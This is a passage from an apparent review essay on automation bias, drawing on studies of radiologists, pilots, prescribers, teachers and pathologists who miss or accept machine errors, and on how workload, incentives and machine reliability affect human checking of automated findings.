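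The study is small and used a single vendor's system, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, far more than readers would expect in practice. The readers also had little experience of working with AI. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, since it suggests that a machine's failure to flag a cancer can influence people even if they haven't seen it perform well for years.

A narrower search isn't always harmful, and directing attention is much of what these tools are for. Jessie Gommers and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers reports that radiologists with AI spent more time on the flagged areas and less on the rest of the breast. Their ability to tell cancers from healthy cases improved slightly on a measure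 that combines all possible thresholds for recall, though Hall (2025) notes that sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. This shift in attention is harmless when the AI has flagged the right place, but it leaves radiologists less time to find a cancer that the AI missed.

### Evidence from ordinary work

Machine errors are far more common in laboratory studies than in reviewers' everyday work, so the percentages from these studies do not directly apply to that work. Field studies can measure overall results, but they can rarely measure what share of the problems missed by the machine reviewers catch.

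American screening centres widely adopted computer-aided detection in the 2000s. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared centres before and after they introduced it and found that readers became less accurate because they raised more false alarms. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity did not fall, so the study does not directly support the worry about omission errors.

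Lehman and colleagues (2015) analysed mammograms read by 271 radiologists in American practices between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with detection software and 87.3% without it. Many of the radiologists read mammograms both with and without the software, so their own results could serve as the baseline. For this group, the odds of catching a cancer with the software were about half the odds without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). The interval is wide and almost reaches 1, which would mean no effect, and different women were screened in the two conditions. Still, the result is what one would expect if readers relied on the software to find cancers for them.

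Programmes that use modern AI report better results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* collects several of them. In Sweden's MASAI trial, readers with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.1 without it. Detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark's national programme.

These gains can occur even when readers do much worse on the cancers that the AI misses. If an AI system misses one cancer in ten, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points, as it did in the study by Taib and colleagues, overall sensitivity drops by 3.2 points. A gain of about 3.6 points on the other nine cancers in ten offsets this. A screening programme may reasonably accept that trade-off, since one missed cancer is about as bad as another.

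People also make omission errors when they have nothing to gain from skipping checks. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket with more than 1,500 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose about an hour after the ship left Bermuda. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and does not account for wind or current. The receiver chirped briefly and showed a small "DR" on its display. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions for more than 30 hours, and the ship ended up 17 miles off course.

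The bridge had an alarm that was meant to catch this kind of error by comparing the GPS position with a separate dead-reckoning estimate. But the GPS receiver was itself using dead reckoning, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour from the same receiver, so the chart always showed the ship on its intended course.

The ship's officers had other evidence that it was off course. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy, saw a radar echo at about the right place and time, and took it for that buoy without confirming it by eye, but it was a different buoy. His successor on watch never saw the next buoy, but he told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on its track. Lookouts later reported lights that did not belong on the planned route, and he did not act on those reports.

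One accident offers no comparison with crews navigating without GPS, and ships ran aground long before GPS existed. But the officers' reasoning resembles that of a radiologist who finds a shadow and dismisses it because the software did not mark it. The officers had time to check their position and could have done so with little effort. A second navigation receiver, which used land-based radio signals and did not depend on the broken antenna, was working on the bridge throughout the voyage.

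## Accepting wrong findings that the machine asserts

The missing alarm was part of the trouble on the *Royal Majesty*, but the officers also made a commission error by accepting the wrong position that the GPS receiver displayed.

A wrong finding may be easier to catch than an omission because it gives reviewers somewhere to look, but they can still accept it in two ways. Suppose a pilot gets a false warning that her left engine is on fire. She may shut the engine down without checking the relevant gauges, and so never see the evidence against the warning. Or she may read the gauges, see that the engine is healthy, and decide that the warning is more likely to be right than she is. These two errors correspond to Jovchevski and colleagues' weak and strong forms of automation bias.

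### Pilots and the wrong engine

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put airline crews through a simulated flight in which both engines showed signs of damage. An electronic checklist advised crews to shut down the engine that the ordinary instruments showed to be in better condition. Of the crews with this checklist, 75% shut that engine down, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist, so the electronic advice accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. Crews with the electronic checklist also discussed much less information before acting, which suggests that they took the first route and stopped looking once they had an answer.

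In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. During the simulated flight a message falsely reported an engine fire, without the other indications that normally accompany one. Every pilot shut the engine down. The study had no group without the message, but a pilot with no warning has no reason to shut down a healthy engine. Omission errors, on failures that the automation did not report, reached 55%.

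Sixty-seven percent of these pilots later recalled supporting signs of fire that had never appeared. Shutting down the engine on a doubtful warning may have been prudent, since an aircraft can fly on its remaining engine and an engine fire can destroy it. However, a pilot who had knowingly acted on the message alone would have had no need to remember other signs. Either the message changed what the pilots thought they saw at the time, or they filled in the evidence afterwards to fit what they had done. In both cases their account of what they had checked was wrong, though they presumably gave it in good faith. An institution that asks its reviewers to write down their reasons after signing could collect accounts that are wrong in the same way.

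Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, measured the effect of wrong advice against an unaided baseline. Pilots flew a simulator in conditions where ice forms on the wings or the tail. The two kinds of icing require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other makes things worse. Pilots stalled in 30% of encounters without a decision aid, 18% with correct advice, and 89% with wrong advice.

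### Weighing one's own reading against the machine's

To say that a reviewer gave a machine's finding too much weight, one needs an account of the right weight. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. If 1 in 5 models is dangerous, the odds of danger are 1 to 4. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up with dangerous models than with safe ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the economist David Grether proposed in 1980 to describe people's departures from the rule by putting a weight on each term:

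log posterior odds = log prior odds + *a* × log likelihood ratio of one's own reading + *b* × log likelihood ratio of the machine's finding.

The prior odds are the odds before either piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after both. A reviewer who follows Bayes' rule has *a* = *b* = 1 if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Independence here means that among dangerous models, and also among safe ones, knowing her reading would not help predict the machine's.

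Suppose an inspector starts with even odds that a model is dangerous. She samples the transcript and finds a pattern four times as common in safe models as in dangerous ones. The automated report classes the model as dangerous, a result six times as common with dangerous models as with safe ones. With *a* = 1, her conclusion depends on *b* as follows.

| Weight on the machine's finding (*b*) | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
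|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 to 4 | 38% |
| 1 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 36 to 4 | 90% |

At 60%, she has good reason both to take the report seriously and to keep reading. At 90%, she may see no point in reading further. At 38%, she leans towards dismissing the report, even though on this evidence it is more likely right than wrong. Her verdict changes at a weight of about 0.77.

The two routes to a commission error differ in this model. An inspector who never opens the transcript has only the machine's 6 to 1 to go on, so she puts the probability of danger at 86%. She weighs that evidence correctly but lacks the reading she could have made herself. The other route is to read the transcript but give it too little weight. If an inspector gives her own reading half its proper weight (*a* = 0.5), the odds become 6 to 2 and the probability 75%.

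Giving the machine's evidence too much weight does the most harm when that evidence is only moderately strong. Suppose the report is three times as common with dangerous models as with safe ones, and the correct odds that this model is dangerous are 3 to 4, or 43%. The model is probably safe. An inspector who gives the report twice its proper weight (*b* = 2) arrives at odds of 9 to 4, or 69%, and condemns a model that she would have passed without the machine. When the machine's evidence is overwhelming, doubling its weight doesn't change her decision, because she would have accepted the finding anyway.

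### Radiologists given wrong categories

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested the categories on their screens, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and experience of each group of radiologists.

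| Readers | Mean experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The falls of 37 to 60 points do not isolate the harm done by wrong suggestions. The 79.7% score includes any help from correct suggestions, and it comes from different mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the readers without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reports. If inexperienced readers working alone would have got half of each set right, correct suggestions raised their score by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. Without results from unaided readers, nobody can say how much of the 60-point fall came from wrong suggestions. They very probably did some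 harm, since getting fewer than one in five right is a poor score for any doctor who reads mammograms.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the study's machine was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The study is therefore better evidence that experts can follow wrong suggestions than of how often they do so at work.

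The inexperienced readers had some reason to defer to the AI. They rated its accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten. Someone who could tell that the first ten suggestions were all correct might reasonably have expected the next to be correct about 11 times in 12, but the AI was right in 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70%. In the model, a beginner's own reading might be worth 1.5 to 1 and an expert's 10 to 1, so the same machine finding will outweigh the beginner's reading but not the expert's, even if both weigh the evidence properly.

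But the readers sometimes overruled the machine. Following it every time would have given them a score of 70% on the 40 test cases. If the percentages in the table apply to those cases, the inexperienced readers got about 62% right overall and the very experienced about 71%. Each group rejected correct suggestions about one time in five. Experience made readers better at rejecting wrong suggestions but hardly changed how often they accepted correct ones. A single label such as "over-trust" does not describe the inexperienced readers well, because they accepted wrong suggestions and rejected correct ones in the same session.

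Unlike the mammography study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) also measured how radiologists performed without AI, though it tested only nine. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst. Each radiologist judged the same 20 scans with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present).

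On the arteries the AI had wrongly marked, the three inexperienced readers gave a rating of 1 in 19 of 30 judgements without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The three moderately experienced readers gave that rating 18 times without the AI and 14 times with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The three very experienced readers gave it 19 times in both cases. Most of the ratings that rose had been 1 without the AI, so the false marks made readers doubt judgements they had been sure of on their own.

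Much of the shift seems to have been toward doubt, which is a milder outcome than a wrong diagnosis. The inexperienced readers correctly cleared 81% of aneurysm-free patients without the AI and 66% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their recommendations changed more. For the falsely marked arteries, they asked for a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI and 9 times without it. The same readers found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI, and many hospitals would accept more false alarms in exchange for that improvement.

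Some of the follow-up may have had nothing to do with whether readers believed the AI. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. Another said that the doctors who order the scans become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. A reader can therefore make this kind of commission error after weighing the evidence correctly, because contradicting the machine could cause legal trouble or require a justification.

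There is less evidence on doctors who follow written advice from language models. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. One group saw the suggestions unaltered. The other group reasoned less accurately after the researchers had inserted clinically serious errors into its suggestions for three of the six cases. The trial had no group without advice, so it shows that bad advice is worse than ordinary advice but not whether it is worse than none.

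### A wrong number as a starting point

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to end up too close to it, even when they try to correct for it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, in experiments that did not involve automation. A reviewer who reads the machine's finding first may start from it and adjust as she examines the evidence, typically by too little.

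In the weighting model, anchoring on the machine's finding looks like a low *a*, since her own evidence moves her less than it should. Anchoring can also change how she reads the evidence. A faint irregularity may look more suspicious inside a coloured outline, so she scores evidence at 2 to 1 for "safe" that she would otherwise have scored at 4 to 1. Her final odds are then 6 to 2, the same as when she read the evidence correctly and gave it half weight. An experimenter can't tell the two effects apart from her verdict alone, and needs to record her reading before she sees the machine's. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the AI's marks first, so both effects were possible.

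A study of teachers marking schoolwork gives a clearer example of contrary evidence in plain view. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark and asked them to revise it. They told each teacher, at random, that either a fellow teacher or an AI system had given the mark. The news site Silicon Canals describes one version, which went to some of the 1,339 teachers. Four of the exercise's five parts were ticked, which made the work worth eight points, but the mark shown was five. Teachers could see this error without searching for it or having special expertise.

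When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI system finished, on average, 22% further from the correct mark than those who believed it came from a colleague. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou attributes this to people reading strictness, but not leniency, as a sign of competence in an AI system. The statistical analysis fits her account, since teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility explained over half of the effect for harsh marks. However, the experiment did not randomise those beliefs, and teachers who had just let a harsh mark stand had a motive to rate its source as able.

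Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who described themselves as confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. An institution that recruits reviewers for their ease with AI may therefore be choosing people who are less likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong.

The 22% measures only the effect of the label. Both groups saw a wrong number before giving their own, so both could anchor on it, and comparing them leaves out any harm the number did to both. The full harm of showing a teacher a wrong AI mark, compared with showing her no mark, could be much larger. That comparison is the one that matters to an institution deciding whether to show its reviewers the output at all. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a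 human expert. In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, however, only the AI label had a significant effect. It seems that people often follow wrong advice from any source they respect, and that the word "AI" sometimes increases that respect.

### Radiologists who gave the machine too little weight

The largest of these experiments with radiologists appears to contradict much of the above. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report that radiologists on average gave an AI system's predictions too little weight. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI and the radiologists each gave a probability for each abnormality. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers,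 because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Access to the AI reduced the average distance between their probabilities and its own by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Access to the clinical history improved their accuracy by about 4%. The AI's average effect was zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. It made the radiologists more accurate when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its own prediction was uncertain. Radiologists who were unsure without the AI also benefited from it, while those who were confident that nothing was wrong did worse with it.

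To see why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights in Grether's formula from the 68 radiologists who had judged the same X-rays both with and without the AI. In the version that fitted best, the weight was 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own. Their version also applies the second weight to the prior odds, which makes no difference when those are even. An inspector with these weights would put the probability of danger in the earlier example at about 32%, when the correct answer was 60%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's evidence "automation neglect".

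However, neglect alone cannot explain the harm. Someone who gives her own evidence full weight and the machine's less than full weight adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. If her verdict changes, it changes to the one Bayes' rule recommends, and if it doesn't, she is no worse off than without the machine. The 0.88 is close enough to full weight for this reasoning to apply roughly, so the experts must also be making a second mistake.

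That second mistake is double counting. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so she has already taken into account part of what the AI reports. The model fits best when it assumes that radiologists ignore this overlap and treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence. In the inspector's case, suppose that the grading software based its verdict largely on passages she has also read, and that once her reading is taken into account, the report favours "dangerous" by only 2 to 1. The correct odds are then 2 to 4, or a probability of 33%. If she treats the report as independent and gives it full weight, she still arrives at 60%. If she gives it half weight, she arrives at 38%, so in this example underweighting the report offsets most of the error from double counting.

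A fixed discount doesn't work in every case, because sometimes the machine's finding should move the radiologist's estimate the other way. If an AI gives a 40% chance of a condition that 1 in 10 patients have, that prediction on its own is evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who already thought the condition likely, because she noticed the same shadow as the AI, should perhaps become less confident on learning that the AI gave only 40%. For AI predictions between 20% and 60%, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists on average raised their estimates when a person following Bayes' rule would have lowered them. The AI made their judgements worse in this range.

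The results therefore conflict less than the headlines do. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the machine's evidence more weight than one's own, and their average radiologist did the opposite. If automation bias instead means making errors that one would not have made without the machine, many of the same radiologists showed it whenever an uncertain prediction moved them away from a correct judgement. The average weight also covers all the machine's outputs, most of them useful, whereas Dratsch and colleagues studied what happened when the output was wrong.

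The experiments also presented the AI differently. Dratsch's readers saw a definite category, after the AI had given ten correct ones in a row. Agarwal's readers saw a probability, which they had to interpret before making a decision, and they had studied the AI's accuracy figures and 50 worked examples beforehand. Either difference might explain some of the gap, but neither study varied either one.

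The estimate of 0.26 deserves some caution because Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and the number depends on assumptions about what the radiologists took into account. The estimated weight on the AI is 0.53 when the analysis allows for overlap between the two readings and for the patient's other abnormalities. In every version they tried, the weight on the AI was well below the weight on the radiologist's own reading, so the evidence that radiologists underweight the AI is stronger than the evidence for how much they do so. The reference answers are also the opinions of five specialists, so a radiologist who disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong about the patient.

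Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's findings with their own properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, later made a similar case with the cardiologist Eric Topol. RSNA (2025) quotes him as saying that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separating the roles prevents commission errors when a radiologist works alone, since she has no machine finding to accept. But it also leaves no reviewer to catch the AI's errors in the cases it decides alone.

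Correcting the weights by instruction would also be difficult because they varied among radiologists. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Telling all of them to trust the AI more would help those who give it too little weight but hurt those who already give it too much.

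## Workload, time pressure and the effort of checking

A reviewer can weigh the machine's finding against her own reading only if she has had time to make one. Overwork is therefore an obvious explanation for missed machine errors, but "workload" can mean the other tasks a reviewer has to do at the same time, the time she has for each case, or the effort each check takes. A pilot who watches an engine gauge while steering by hand has competing tasks, but checking the gauge takes only a glance. For an inspector with one report to review and no other duties, a check still takes a lot of effort if the transcript runs to thousands of pages.

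Experiments disagree about whether workload makes automation bias worse. Some of the disagreement disappears once one asks which of these the researchers changed.

### Competing tasks

Researchers long held that automation bias appears only when people do several things at once. One basis for this view is an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in which participants in a flight simulation steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated system that dealt with engine faults. When the system missed a fault, they had to notice it themselves. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

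Participants doing all three tasks detected 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected close to 100% whether its reliability was constant or varied.

The near-perfect score shows that the faults were easy to see for anyone who was paying attention. The participants who caught 82% had the same three tasks as those who caught only a third, so three tasks did not overwhelm people. Similarly, Skitka's student pilots without an automated aid had the same joystick to control as those with one, and they still noticed 97% of the events that the aid failed to announce. Competing tasks seem to cause people to miss faults when combined with a machine that appears to be working well, because the tasks give them something more useful to attend to.

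The automation in the 1993 experiment failed repeatedly, so participants could learn that it needed watching. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested people on a single failure instead, and about half of those with multiple tasks missed it. Because each person saw only one failure, the result doesn't show how a given person would do over a series of them. But a single failure after a long run of correct output is closer to what most reviewers face at work.

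### Time for each case

Reviewers with only one task can still have too little time for it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in the tumour-cell experiment mentioned earlier, which found a 7% rate of automation bias. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images without AI, then did the same at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate shown. A ten-second countdown ran on the screen for half the images in each round. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

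Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of the 280 assisted estimates made with a countdown and 19 of the 280 made without one, about 7% in each case. Time pressure therefore had no visible effect on how often this happened, but with so few cases the study could have missed a real one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points fewer to 4 more, which is wide relative to the 7% rate.

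Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. In the 38 cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. I would not put much weight on that gap. Each average comes from 19 estimates, and their errors varied so widely (standard deviations of 17 and 21 points) that chance could easily produce a difference this large.

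The evidence on anchoring, the pull of a number that a person has already seen, is firmer because it uses all 560 estimates. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's unaided estimate and the AI's. Time pressure slightly increased the weight on the AI's estimate, from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and reduced the weight on the expert's own from 0.57 to 0.50. When the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, the final estimate tended to be 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it.

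Giving the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure could be reasonable, because the experts' own readings became less reliable. Without the AI, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, so experts using the AI under the countdown still did better than experts working alone without one. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though less strongly, and ten seconds gave them little chance to find out which estimates were poor.

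The experts were more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more in the cases where they felt more confident. Letting reviewers request more time on the cases they doubt would therefore be a poor way to catch the AI errors they had accepted.

A countdown is also an unusual kind of time pressure. Pathologists normally make these estimates quickly by eye, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that in hospitals the pressure comes from the number of cases. A pathologist with a long queue can hurry through the easy cases to save time for the hard ones, but a fixed countdown prevents this. Earlier experiments on other tasks had mixed results. Some found that people relied more on automation under time constraints, and others found that they relied on it less.

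### When the check itself is hard

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, challenged the view that automation bias occurs only when people have competing tasks. They reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, in which participants could do the task by hand and verify the machine's output. They rated how complex each task was to verify. Automation bias also appeared when people had only one task, typically a diagnostic rather than a monitoring task that was complex to verify.

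This is compatible with the near-perfect detection that Parasuraman and colleagues found in single-task monitoring. Checking a gauge means comparing a reading with its normal range, while checking a diagnosis can mean gathering and interpreting several pieces of evidence, which isn't easy even with no other task to do. The review is better evidence that the pattern exists than of its size, because few of the 40 studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

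Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tried to vary the difficulty directly in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), the experiment with 120 medical students whose error rates appeared earlier. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. Depending on the scenario, the software flagged the dangerous medicine, missed it and flagged a safe one instead, or gave no alerts. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could open a drug reference with the information needed to check them.

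Some lists had three medicines and some had eight. In a third version, an unrelated dose calculation interrupted students who were working on a short list.

| Share of students who missed the dangerous medicine | No alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Three medicines | 46% | 79% |
| Three medicines, with an interruption | 55% | 79% |
| Eight medicines | 48% | 75% |

Wrong alerts did harm in every row, but neither the longer list nor the interruption increased it. This is only weak evidence that difficulty doesn't matter. Without alerts, students missed nearly half the dangerous medicines even on the short lists and did hardly any worse on the long ones, so Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two were too similar in difficulty. The interruption may also have been too mild, because partly completed orders stayed on the screen and showed students where they had stopped.

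A longer list also doesn't make a false alert harder to check. The student needs to read one entry in the reference, whether the list has three medicines or eight. When students weren't interrupted, they withheld the falsely flagged medicine in 69% of the short lists and 64% of the long ones.

A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), used the software's log of when students opened the reference. In scenarios where they opened it, students spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. Students who did not open the entry for a falsely flagged medicine were more likely to withhold that medicine.

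The log also shows that students spent about 34% of their time on the reference for short lists and 20% for long ones. Applied to the median times for the whole task, these percentages come to about a minute in both cases, or roughly 18 seconds per medicine on a short list and 8 on a long one. The figures are approximate, since the medians also include scenarios in which nobody opened the reference. They are consistent with students setting aside a certain amount of effort for checking and spending less of it on each medicine when the list is longer.

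Students often made mistakes even after opening the right reference entry. When the alerts were wrong, 46% of students missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the entry that would have identified it, compared with 35% when they had no alerts. Of those who read the entry contradicting a false alert, about 46% followed the alert anyway. Finding the evidence took only a click, but reading it closely and working out what it meant for the patient took more effort.

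Another analysis of this experiment found that students who missed the dangerous medicine experienced lower cognitive load, meaning less mental effort, than those who caught it. If overload had caused the misses, their load should have been higher. More likely, checking takes effort and the students who missed the error did less of it. A reviewer who reports a comfortable workload may therefore have stopped checking. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing cognitive load to limit automation bias, but that helps only if reviewers put the effort they save into checking.

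### The cost of disagreeing

A reviewer who finds an error may have to do more work as a result. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied this extra work in the experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports and had to say whether the value an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and put errors in some of them. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the others also had to type the right one.

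Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer values, so they let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra step seems to have made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether or not it was wrong.

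Four of the seven scored values were wrong, but errors are much rarer in most real work. If only one value in 100 were wrong, almost all the change in overall accuracy would come from the drop in mistaken rejections. An institution that looked only at overall accuracy could then count the typing rule as a success even though its reviewers caught fewer of the machine's errors.

Typing a correction is strictly a cost of acting on a check, which the reviewer pays only if she finds an error. Call it *r*. Subtracting it from *L*, the loss that catching an error avoids, changes the earlier condition for a worthwhile check to

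*p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*) > *c*.

This leaves out mistaken rejections. If most of the loss falls on other people, the reviewer's own share of *L* may be smaller than *r*. Even a quick check is then not worth making from her point of view, because she would rather not act on what she found. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether the AI's values are right and another correct the rejected ones.

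In the experiment, the difficulty of a check also depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. One company's value was correct, but recognizing this required knowing about two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

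More effort would probably not have closed that gap. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Longer working time did go with somewhat better accuracy after Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors, but extra time does little to help someone who doesn't know the rule. The participants were online workers, and emissions specialists might have found the same errors easy. The study also had no unaided baseline.

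### Why fewer duties may not be enough

A simple calculation shows when relieving a reviewer of other work will help. Suppose she receives *n* findings a week, has *T* hours to review them, and needs *c* hours to check each one properly. She can check a share *T* / (*n* × *c*) of the findings, capped at 100%. If she chooses which to check at random and catches nothing in the rest, her catch rate is that share multiplied by *d*, the probability that a check reveals an error that is present. The table assumes that *d* is 0.7 and that she works 40 hours a week, half of them on other duties unless otherwise noted.

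| Situation | Findings per week | Hours per check | Share checked | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With other duties | 20 | 4 | 25% | 17.5% |
| No other duties | 20 | 4 | 50% | 35% |
| No other duties, half the findings | 10 | 4 | 100% | 70% |
| Long checks, with other duties | 20 | 100 | 1% | 0.7% |
| Long checks, no other duties | 20 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

Removing the reviewer's other duties doubles the catch rate whether a check takes 4 hours or 100, but with long checks nearly every error still gets through. For the participants who only monitored gauges, each check took so little time that anyone without other duties could make all of them. The online workers who didn't know the emissions rules had a low *d*, so they would have missed most of those errors however few tables they had to check.

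Real reviewers can also glance at every finding instead of checking a few properly, as the students with long lists seem to have done. That raises the share of findings they have looked at but lowers *d*. Before deciding how many findings to assign, an institution should time competent reviewers who have no other work as they fully check cases with seeded errors, and record how many of the errors they catch. If a full check doesn't fit into the time available, removing the reviewer's other work will help less than giving her fewer findings or making each one quicker to verify, for example with an explanation that directs her to the decisive evidence.

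## Why a more reliable machine is harder to check

An institution that can't give its reviewers more time may buy a better machine instead. The better machine makes fewer errors, so the results usually improve. But the remaining errors tend to be harder to catch, because the reviewer seldom sees one and has nearly always been right to trust the machine. The 1993 flight simulation gave an early hint of this. Its participants caught far fewer failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

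Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States have studied this problem in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that verify that states use nuclear material peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs these inspections, has expressed interest in using deep learning models to review surveillance data and monitor open sources, according to *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021).

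### Searching for a letter

In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, the Sandia team of Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues used a search task designed so that anyone could do it without training. Participants looked at images of grey letters on a cloudy background and decided whether any of the letters was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The others were L-like shapes with the crossbar off centre. People working alone judged 79% of the images correctly.

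Other participants saw a blue box around the letter that a machine learning algorithm had supposedly identified as a T, or no box if it had supposedly found none. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to simulate a model that was right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the images. The simulation kept the errors from falling on unusually hard images, as a real model's errors might.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account and reports an unaided accuracy of 80%. In the first experiment with boxes, 208 online workers judged 120 images each. Their overall accuracy rose from 87% with the worst model to 97% with the best, but the share of the model's errors that they caught followed a different pattern.

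| Model's accuracy | Workers' overall accuracy | False positives caught | False negatives caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

The table leaves out images in which the box marked an L but a T was elsewhere, because a worker who accepted the wrong box would have answered correctly by accident.

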